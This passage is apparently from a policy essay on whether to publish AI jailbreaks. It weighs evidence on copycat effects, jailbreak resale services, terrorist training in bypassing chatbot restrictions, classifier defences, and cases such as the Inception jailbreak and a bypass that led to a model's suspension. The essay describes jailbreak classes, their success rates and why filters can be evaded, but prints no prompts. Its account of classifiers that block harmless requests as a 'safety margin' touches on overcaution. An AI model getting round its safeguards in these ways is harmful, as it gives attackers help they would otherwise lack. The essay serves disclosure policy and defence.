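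These are observational studies, and none of the 31 had a low risk of bias. Results for celebrities varied widely between studies, and small studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. An earlier review of 55 studies found an increase in only 36% of them. Still, *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 review of several kinds of imitation, treats suicide as the best-established case. It also reports that the effect depends on content, since stories describing a method were associated with more suicides and stories about people coping with a crisis were associated with fewer.

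Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded 19 studies of newly emerging methods, partly because those studies tended to follow events for longer. This exclusion leaves the biggest gap for AI misuse, because a new jailbreak is an emerging method. If publishing a method has any effect, the effect should be largest when readers could not already have known the method, and the 30% figure doesn't cover that situation.

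The evidence from Vienna is closer to an experiment, because the coverage itself changed. Subway suicides there rose sharply from 1984 to mid-1987. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines for the media and persuaded newspapers to stop reporting individual cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) found that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck) counted attempts as well as deaths and found a fall of more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second.

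The fall was large, but it happened in one city with no comparison group. The guidelines also came at the end of an unusual rise, when some fall was likely anyway. People might have turned to other methods, although the national figures suggest that most did not. After the guidelines, Austria had about 81 fewer suicides a year than a statistical model predicted (margin of error 13 to 149). Most of the reduction was in areas where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

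Viennese newspapers agreed to stop reporting subway suicides altogether, so their experience does not show whether leaving out only the method would have worked. Sonneck, in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, suggested that if media reports influence suicide at all, the influence is substantial only for particular methods. A subway suicide is unusually visible, and readers who had never thought of it would learn from the same headline that it is possible and how it is done. Some AI misuse is similar, because reporting that somebody used a chatbot to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone already explains most of the trick.

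### Hijackings

Hijackers have more in common with people who misuse AI, because many of them planned carefully and wanted money or some other practical gain. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) summarises the most detailed early study of imitation among hijackers, Robert Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Holden separated hijackers who wanted to be flown somewhere from those who made other demands, usually for money, and fitted a mathematical model of contagion, in which one event raises the rate of later ones.

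By one estimate, each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Imitation accounted for 53% of the rate of transport attempts and 85% of the rate of extortion attempts. Failed hijackings had no measurable effect on later attempts.

This suggests that a wave of hijackings ends when each success leads, on average, to less than one further success. If each success leads to two attempts, the wave grows when more than half of them succeed and dies out when fewer than half do. Airports could therefore end the wave by making hijacking fail more often, without stopping the news coverage.

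Dugan and colleagues tested the idea on a larger set of 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003, with the best information on the 828 before 1986. They too found that attempts came faster after a cluster of hijackings only if those hijackings had succeeded. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts, though not those by terrorists. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, fewer hijackers tried to go there.

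A rival explanation is that hijackers responded to their chances of success rather than to news of other hijackings. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, by the economist William Landes, linked the fall in hijackings to higher risks of arrest and prison and to longer sentences. He estimated that without passenger screening and the higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place. If security is lax for a year, several hijackings can succeed close together even if no hijacker has heard of the others. But the explanations are partly compatible, since most people learn from the news how likely hijackers are to get away with it.

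The clearest lesson for misuse reports is that it matters whether the misuse succeeded. Companies' threat reports mostly describe misuse they have stopped, which seems to be the safer kind to publicise. An account of the breach of nine Mexican agencies is riskier, even if it includes little about the method. But companies can describe misuse as stopped even when it achieved its aim. Dugan and colleagues used the Federal Aviation Administration's definition of success, which counts the September 11 hijackings as failures because the hijackers died. Similarly, a company may report a disruption when it bans an account after the thieves have copied the records, though a potential copycat would see that the theft worked.

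Using a code name for an attacker in a threat report protects people from false accusations, but it may not stop readers from admiring an attacker who got away. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an American airline, parachuted from the plane and disappeared. A rash of extortion hijackings followed, and Cooper became a folk hero even though the public never learned his real name.

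### Mass killings and poisoned medicine

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) applied a similar model to American violence in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*. They assumed that each event raises the chance of another, and that this increase fades exponentially. They estimated how long the increase lasts and how many new events each event causes, allowing the background rate to change over time. For the first three groups below, the increase lasted about 12 or 13 days on average.

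| Kind of event | Number of events | New events caused by each (95% interval) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | under 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with three or fewer deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 0.18 |

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion for the smaller shootings and suggested that these happen too often to be sensational. That would fit an explanation based on attention, but the table supports it only weakly. The estimate for the smaller shootings is 0.28, about the same as for the others, but the data are too noisy to rule out zero.

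The model also includes no measure of news coverage. Towers and colleagues inferred a role for national media partly from geography, since events close together in time were not especially close together in space. Anything else that raised the risk of shootings across the country for two weeks could produce the same pattern. In 2018, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek re-examined the mass killings of 2006 to 2013 and found no significant evidence of short-term contagion. The evidence of contagion is much weaker for these attacks than for suicide.

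*Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) distinguishes coverage that incites people to act from coverage that lets attackers learn from their predecessors. A model in which the effect fades within two weeks is suited to finding incitement. Somebody who studies an earlier attack may need months to prepare, and by then the model would count the new attack as unrelated to the earlier one. The suicide studies have the same limitation because they followed events for at most two months. A skilled attacker who reads a technical report in March and uses it in November would not show up in these kinds of studies.

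The Tylenol poisonings show that a simple count of copycats can be badly misleading. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller that somebody had laced with cyanide. Time magazine describes "a slew of copycats" and reports 270 tampering incidents across the country in the following month. A 1982 magazine article quoted by Snopes gives the same total, but adds that the Food and Drug Administration had judged only 36 of the incidents to be genuine. Many people had blamed ordinary nausea or headaches on poison. EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol* gives a lower total of almost 200 incidents in two months.

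None of these figures comes with the number of tamperings in an ordinary month, so even the 36 may include some that would have happened anyway. Publicity also makes people more likely to look for incidents and report them. After a well-publicised jailbreak, an AI company would probably receive more reports of jailbreaks even if the number of attempts had not changed.

The poisonings also attracted opportunists. EBSCO notes that one man tried to extort a million dollars from the manufacturer, although the authorities believed he had not poisoned anything. He needed to know only that the company was frightened, which he could learn from the news.

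### Attacks on published software weaknesses

Software provides the closest comparison, because attackers act on technical information and computers can record what they do. In a 2006 paper, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used records from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up only to attract attacks, to study whether attacks increase after disclosure. They compared secret weaknesses, published weaknesses without a patch, and published weaknesses with one.

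Patched weaknesses attracted the most attacks on average, because a patch shows attackers where the weakness was and many people are slow to install it. When a company patched a weakness that was already public, attacks fell at first and then gradually increased. When it patched a weakness that nobody had published, attacks jumped and then declined. Attacks were therefore worst when attackers learned of a weakness and its patch at the same time, as they do under coordinated disclosure. Coordinated disclosure can still be worthwhile for ordinary software, because customers who install the patch are protected.

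The results don't fully support either side of the disclosure debate. Attacks on secret weaknesses grew slowly until publication and then declined quickly, so secrecy did not prevent them. But honeypots mostly record automated attacks on any computer that can be reached, and are unlikely to attract someone targeting a particular hospital.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found a much larger effect in 2012, using records from 11 million computers. They identified 18 weaknesses that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before anyone published them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000, as use of the weaknesses spread from a few people quietly attacking chosen targets to many people attacking anybody.

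Attackers already wanted those 18 weaknesses, though, so the multiplier doesn't apply to the typical published weakness. Jay Jacobs and colleagues looked at about 76,000 weaknesses published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of attacks on only about 5% of them. Most publications produce no known copycats and a few produce enormous numbers, so the average effect is a poor guide to any single disclosure. The effect of a disclosure depends on whether many attackers can use the weakness easily and profitably, as they probably can with a universal jailbreak.

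The interval between disclosure and attack has also shrunk. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers exploited weaknesses an average of 63 days after a patch in 2018 and 2019, but only five days after in 2023. AI has since made the work faster, which was one reason for Project Zero's shorter deadlines. In May 2026, Google disclosed what it believes is the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown weakness, according to ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026).

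Evidence from software is much better than evidence from hijackings or shootings for judging the effect of publishing a method, but it is still confounded. Researchers tend to write and publish working attacks for the weaknesses that look most useful, and criminals are drawn to the same ones. A weakness with a public exploit would therefore attract more attacks than average even if nobody downloaded the exploit. Bilge and Dumitraş found a sudden jump in attacks after disclosure, which is harder to explain this way because disclosure did not change the weaknesses themselves.

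### The trade in jailbreaks

People shared chatbot jailbreaks almost from the start. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them into 131 communities of related jailbreaks. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and one of the most effective jailbreaks stayed online for over 240 days. Over the year, sharing shifted from discussion forums towards websites that collect prompts.

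This is good evidence that people copy, modify and store posted methods, but it does not show how many used them to hurt anyone. Many posters were probably showing off or trying to get a chatbot to write something rude. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes much of the early sharing as noisy and unverified, and the prompts often did not work. The numbers are also out of date, because chatbots and their safeguards have changed several times since 2023.

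A market has since grown up for people who don't want to learn how to jailbreak a model. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool based on SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok that appeared on a criminal forum in February 2025. The tool instructed Grok to ignore its safeguards, so customers didn't have to do it themselves.

In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown analyzed a newer service of this kind, Kriminal. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the service presents itself as an independent AI without restrictions, but the code that its website sends to visitors identifies its suppliers and shows that it runs mostly on Grok. Kriminal adds a jailbreak to each request and sells the answers, with paid plans starting at $12.99 a month. It also offers Anthropic's Claude, although the code doesn't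 show how it gets access. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's terms of use forbid both jailbreaking and the resale of its output.

Customers of a service like Kriminal never see the jailbreak and don't have to know that there is one. If one competent reader builds a published jailbreak into such a service, thousands of people may use it without having read the report. Counting only the readers who try a published method themselves would then miss most of the harm. However, ThreatDown found no sign of where Kriminal's operators got their jailbreak, and they may have written it themselves. They may also have bought it, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a researcher without a well-paid, legitimate place to report a jailbreak may sell it on the black market.

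It is unclear how many people use Kriminal. Its website claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user, while the cheapest paid plan includes around 200 a month. Even if the seller's figures are true, most customers have hardly used it. ThreatDown sells protection against cybercrime, so it has some incentive to make the trade look large, but its finding about the suppliers is based on code that others could check.

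Fame seems to have helped sellers more than any technical detail did. WormGPT, a notorious early chatbot for criminals, launched in March 2023. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes countless later services that used the name but almost certainly had nothing else in common with the original. This is probably the clearest case of imitation in criminal AI, and people copied the brand. A report that names a criminal service and gives its price, as ThreatDown's report on Kriminal did, may help defenders look for the service's traffic, but it also advertises the service.

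Other criminals don't need a jailbreak. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their publishers labeled uncensored or something similar. These models were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown did not test whether the labels were accurate, and download counts don't show how many people downloaded the models or why. Many were probably hobbyists. But with this many downloads, it is hard to attribute an increase in AI-assisted crime to any particular published jailbreak. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) adds that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as writing fraudulent emails, and copying that idea takes no technical knowledge.

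### Jailbreaking taught in person

An alarming account of people teaching jailbreaks comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied the two main factions of Boko Haram in Nigeria. One of them, Islamic State West Africa Province, belongs to the Islamic State network. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who described using well-known chatbots for planning, weapons and reviewing attacks afterwards.

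They did not describe learning this from published reports. ADF Magazine reports that foreign Islamic State trainers supplied leaders with laptops, encrypted connections and accounts, and taught members to write requests that avoided the chatbots' restrictions. One former member told Juelich that the trainers gathered the senior people in a room and demonstrated on a projector, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The factions then set up their own AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that leaders gave access only to trusted operators.

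Leaving jailbreaks out of public reports would have done little to stop this sort of training once it had begun. The published accounts of the interviews don't identify where the trainers learned their methods, but public jailbreaks and the trainers' own experimentation are both plausible sources. According to Juelich's report, similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, an inference based on the network's sharing of technical skills among its provinces. The interviewees did not see this themselves.

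The interviewees had left the group and were recalling events from memory, and some may have exaggerated or played down their own part. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, so some of the practices the interviewees described may involve older models with weaker safeguards. Interviews also cannot show which attacks would have happened without AI. But they give a reason to doubt that counts of jailbreaks on public websites include the most dangerous users.

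### Why AI copycats are hard to count

Studies of suicide, hijacking and shootings mostly concern events that reached the public through newspapers and television. Few people read technical reports themselves. Far more people heard about the Mexican breach from news stories than from Gambit Security's report, and those stories showed that the attack was possible without teaching anyone how to do it. So the research on violence is a better guide to the effects of publicity, and the research on software to the effects of publishing a method. Neither covers news stories that simplify a technical report and present someone as a villain.

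AI companies could settle more of this with their own records. Anthropic or OpenAI could count the attempts at a particular kind of misuse in the weeks before and after publishing a report about it, but the numbers would probably be too small to show a modest effect. If a company normally detects 20 such attempts a month, that figure would often vary between about 11 and 29 by chance alone. A 13% increase, the size of the effect after celebrity suicides, would add fewer than three attempts. The company would need roughly 500 attempts in each period to distinguish such an increase from chance, or about 90 for a 30% increase. Companies may well see that many attempts at fraud, but hopefully not at biological weapons, so the effect would be hardest to measure for the most serious misuse.

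A company would also have to distinguish a real increase in attempts from better detection. It usually publishes a threat report after it has learned to recognise the misuse, and a new filter will catch people whom the old one missed. The number of detected attempts could therefore rise sharply in the month of publication even if nobody read the report.

A randomized comparison would avoid much of this. A company about to publish 40 similar, low-risk fraud cases could describe the class of method in 20 of them, chosen at random, and omit it from the other 20. If attempts resembling the first 20 then rose faster, the description would be a likely cause, because better detection and general publicity should affect both groups about equally. Nobody should try this with jailbreaks that give help with weapons. The count would also miss copycats who used another company's model, unless the companies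 pooled their figures.

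## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A 45-day embargo gives a company time to fix a reported jailbreak, so that it no longer works for imitators once the report is published. If the company doesn't fix it in time, publication does much the same harm as it would have on day 1, and the embargo has only given people time to prepare. The case for delaying publication therefore depends on whether companies can fix jailbreaks, and people who work on safeguards disagree about this.

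Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "fix". The main dispute is whether a company that has seen one jailbreak can also stop similar ones. Blocking one prompt is easy, and few people expect a model to resist every jailbreak.

### What a company can do about a report

Anthropic protects the models it hosts with classifiers, safety training, access controls and monitoring of past use. Each can be part of the response to a reported jailbreak, and each has drawbacks for honest users.

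A classifier is a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever looks dangerous. It is usually the quickest repair, because the company can train it on examples of the jailbreak without changing the model. But it blocks some harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day about computer security, 1,000 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones blocks 900 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 95% but wrongly blocks 1%, it blocks 50 more malicious requests and about 90,000 more harmless ones.

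Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and says it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. It hasn't said how many such requests it blocks, so outsiders can't judge how much the margin hinders legitimate users.

Further training teaches the model itself to refuse. This takes longer, and the model may learn to refuse innocent requests that resemble the jailbreak. The company also has to make sure its next model refuses the jailbreak too.

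Banning an account stops one person from using it, but others can still use the same jailbreak, and the banned attacker can open another account. A ban doesn't block anyone else's requests, but if the company bans an honest customer by mistake, that customer loses all access through the account. Security researchers are especially at risk, because looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the company's rules.

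Access controls limit risky abilities to people the company has checked. Anthropic expects to block work such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a client's network with permission, until it can better identify legitimate users. Until then, the block applies to legitimate users as well as criminals.

Some jailbreaks are hard to block because defenders routinely make the same requests. The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2026 that the security company LayerX had told Anthropic weeks earlier about a loophole that let people use Claude to attack networks. The loophole was still open, and closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend their networks. The bypass that led the US government to act against Fable 5 raised the same difficulty. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the White House's report on it, argued that the prompts worked because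 they were requests for defensive help. She said that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If she is right, the bypass can be fixed, but the fix may do more harm than the bypass. A company that declines to fix it is not necessarily negligent, although its decision looks the same as neglect to outsiders.

### Blocking a whole class

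In 2024, researchers showed that a defence could block a class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. A company would collect the examples, have a model write many variations on them, and train a classifier on the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their claim that repairs need not take long on this work. It was a research result on the models and jailbreaks of the time, and attackers have since had two years to adapt.

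In 2025 Anthropic tested a broader defence, classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks that nobody had reported yet. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody got answers to more than five. Anthropic then tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

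That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.956^16). In practice similar prompts tend to fail together, so it would probably take more attempts. A classifier therefore works much better with account bans, because each blocked attempt gives the company another reason to close the account.

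On April 30, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, including during long tasks that the model carried out as an agent. *Policy Pulse* reports that an expert needed six hours to develop it. When the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it again found universal jailbreaks within hours. Even if OpenAI had completely blocked the April jailbreak, the fix did not prevent testers from quickly finding others.

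These testers may have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An outsider might need much longer than six hours. This matters less for the comparison between April and July, since the same institute did both tests.

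Quanta Magazine described a theoretical argument by cryptographers, including Jaiden Fairoze, that a filter that uses less computing power than the model it protects will always have holes. Someone can disguise a harmful request so that the model has enough computing power to understand it but the filter does not. A filter as powerful as the model would close this gap, but few companies would pay to run one. The argument proves that holes exist but not that they are easy to find, so the institute's six hours is better evidence of the practical danger.

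The evidence suggests that companies can usually fix a reported jailbreak, and often some related ones, but that others remain. This is enough to justify an embargo on a particular prompt, though it is a weaker reason to think the model is safe after the embargo.

### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting weaknesses because it expects repairs to take long, cross-disciplinary work. It asks people to use the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two options. With the first, a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow the complaint. The second is a form for content that breaks the law in the user's country, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, so a person reporting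 one can only show Google the bad answer.

Google and its critics may both be right about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. If Google means that nobody knows how to make a model resist jailbreaks in general, the institute's results support that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may be making the narrower claim that a company can block a reported class of jailbreaks fairly quickly, which the 2024 result supports.

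Even so, Google's reason doesn't justify its rule. A long repair is a good reason to refuse a 90-day deadline, and perhaps any deadline, but not to refuse the report, because the engineers doing the long-term work need examples of what goes wrong. Google seems to accept part of this, since it helped Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft develop a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. The draft scale lets graders raise the severity of a jailbreak that exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

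Developers that accept jailbreak reports may not fix the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

### VU#667211 and its sequel

The best-documented attempt to handle jailbreaks like software flaws is the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on April 25, 2025. David Kuszmar reported one of the jailbreaks, which he called Inception. It relies on a fictional scenario and affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which works through a conversation of several turns and affected all of these services except Meta AI. Each worked on different companies' models with almost the same wording.

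CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days, and X, the company behind Grok, had 17. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is not on the list of companies notified. The public note described each method in a few sentences and gave its effect, but left out the prompts. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services.

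CERT/CC's note is inconsistent about whether anyone fixed the jailbreaks. According to the note, various affected companies had sent statements and altered their services. But its company-by-company entries contain only one statement, from DeepSeek, and record that the other six companies had sent none. DeepSeek's entry lists it as not affected by Inception, although the main text includes it among the affected services. DeepSeek's statement called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The companies may have made repairs and told CERT/CC by other means, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could not have learned from the note which ones had.

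iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December 5 report on a Greek news site, gives the account of a researcher who had described seven jailbreaks in July, working with people from CERT. The models had given him instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the jailbreaks worked on Claude, and he reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale in November, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He also says Anthropic did not answer his emails.

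This is almost certainly the jailbreak in the 2025 note, since both the finder and the name match. The Greek report links to an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. AInauten, a news aggregator, gives the article's title as *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* and names the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. Kuszmar's word is the only evidence that the jailbreak works again, and Anthropic does not seem to have replied in public.

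If Kuszmar's account is accurate, there are several possible explanations. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything. It may have fixed the jailbreak in the Claude model of the time and lost the fix in later models, as software companies sometimes reintroduce old bugs. Or it may have decided that the answers were not dangerous enough to block. When Anthropic dismissed Pliny's alleged bypass of Fable 5, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. A petrol bomb recipe might fail that test because it is easy to find elsewhere. Advice on enriching uranium sounds much worse, but whether it would help anyone depends on how specific it was.

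Anthropic's standard is reasonable for deciding what to fix first. But "resolved" is a poor word for a jailbreak the company has chosen to tolerate, and a finder who relied on the word might have published the prompts, believing they no longer worked. If Anthropic did make a repair and later lost it, somebody needed to rerun the old prompts on each new model, as Cattell and colleagues proposed. Kuszmar argues that even a basic blacklist of prompts to reject would have caught them. A blacklist is easy to evade by changing a few words, but it would at least have stopped the exact prompts that a careless report might contain.

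### Jailbreaks that work on other companies' models

Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, as Inception does, are not unusual. Schneier's *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* quotes a study that tested a class of jailbreak based on changing literary style on 25 leading commercial and open-weight models. It worked on all kinds of harmful subjects, and more than 90% of attempts succeeded on some companies' models.

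Models probably share weaknesses because developers train them on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. So one company's fix does not make the prompts safe to publish. A finder would need to know that the prompts fail on every other widely used model, and few finders have the time, money or permission to check. A company could test its competitors' models more easily, but it could be accused of attacking them.

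Weaknesses can also persist after a paper reveals them. In June, Willison asked whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks that researchers published in 2023, and pointed to its classifier work as the likely answer. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, and described the jailbreak that alarmed the US government as potentially narrow. If the classifiers do stop the 2023 attacks, publication helped produce a defence, but the defence took years.

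### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, see how people use them, or ban anyone from using them.

In November 2025 the technology company Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open-weight models with automated attacks, using both single prompts and conversations of several turns. It found serious weaknesses in all eight. The paper was mainly concerned with companies that adapt such models for their own products. Only these companies can still fix the problem, because they run the model on their own computers and can put a classifier in front of it. A hospital that has built an appointment system on an open-weight model can benefit from a published jailbreak as it would from a published software flaw, if someone there reads the report.

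A criminal who runs the model on their own computer will not install the classifier, but may not need the jailbreak either. People can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, and ThreatDown has counted thousands of these "uncensored" models posted online. Publishing a jailbreak for a model that already has an uncensored version therefore adds little danger on that model. The greater danger is that the same prompts may also work on hosted models, so a finder who posts a jailbreak because the model can't be fixed could unknowingly publish a bypass for ChatGPT or Claude.

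Open-weight models also limit how much any fix can achieve. In spring 2026 the US government's AI testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, to be about eight months behind the leading commercial models in cyber ability, according to *Policy Pulse*. If that gap holds, a perfect repair of a commercial model keeps a given ability from attackers for roughly eight months, until they can get it from a model that nobody can repair. The delay still helps defenders, but ten years would be much longer than a report needs to stay secret to protect such an ability.

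### What each position would publish

A reported jailbreak may get a lasting fix, a fix that stops only some versions of it, or no fix. Supporters of the three positions would publish different things in each case.

| Outcome | Publish the details | Fix first, then publish | Restricted circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fix holds | Prompts and method, on the day of discovery | Class, effect and dates after the fix, with the prompts only if they also fail on other companies' models | Effect and time to repair; prompts go only to developers and official testers |
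| The fix is narrow | Prompts and method at once, then any variant that gets past the repair | A dated notice that the repair is partial; the class waits for a better one | The fact that the safeguard failed; class and examples go to developers |
| No fix is possible | Prompts and method at once, since waiting gains nothing | Class and effect, once firms that host the model have had time to add filters | Effect only; details go to people who can prepare for the harm |

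The positions differ least when the fix holds. The prompts no longer work on the repaired model, so the main reason to withhold them is that they might work on other systems.

If the company has blocked only the reported wording, the prompts are nearly useless to an attacker, and the most sensitive part of the report is the type of method behind them. An author who cuts the prompts but keeps the explanation of how they worked has removed the wrong part. Other developers still need that explanation, so a private channel between companies does the most good in this case.

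If a jailbreak can't be fixed, the rule of fixing first no longer determines when to publish, and its supporters have to rely on one of the other positions. Immediately publishing a jailbreak that produces insults or spam does little harm and lets firms that use the model know to add their own filters. If the jailbreak gives real help with a pathogen, even supporters of Schneier's version of full disclosure would withhold the details.

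Authors rarely know whether a fix will last when they write the report. The Inception jailbreak apparently looked fixed until somebody tried it again. When a company closes a report, it could publish only the jailbreak's class and effect, then decide whether to publish the prompts after they have also failed on its next model. Leading developers release new models every few months, so the wait would be short, and testing the prompts again would show if the new model had lost the fix.

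## How much a detail adds to what attackers already have

An author deciding whether to print the class of a jailbreak needs to estimate its uplift, meaning what it would let a reader do that they could not do otherwise. This requires comparing an attacker who has the detail with the same attacker using only search engines, existing attack tools and whatever other AI models they can get. Suppose free tools give a criminal a 30% chance of breaking into a small company's network, and a jailbreak from a published report raises it to 32%. The uplift is two percentage points, however alarming the jailbreak looks. If free tools gave the criminal only a 5% chance and the jailbreak still raised it to 32%, the uplift would be 27 points.

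A detail adds less to what attackers already have as free tools improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. A detail that is dangerous to publish now may be harmless in two years, so anyone who withholds it because it would help attackers should set a date to reconsider.

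Public information also varies in how easy it is to find and use. A fraud method scattered across 40 forum posts is public, but a clear summary could still save a criminal a month of work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends recording which bottleneck a model removes, how that changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required, and which physical constraints remain.

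In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how much a detail added to what attackers already had, and a widely used model went offline for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards were supposed to prevent users from accessing the dangerous part of that ability.

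Amazon researchers got past those safeguards within days. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took its report to administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat.

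The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) gives the government's stated grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had apparently never used. Export control experts doubted that it applied, since customers use these models remotely and nobody exports them. CyberScoop reports the reasoning about the bypass, which was that if researchers in the United States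 could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

Officials were thinking about the uplift from the whole model. They believed that only the safeguards kept an exceptional ability from the public, so any way around them was alarming. Anthropic, however, was considering only what this particular bypass added. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases.

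Anthropic then tested the claim on other models and found that less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

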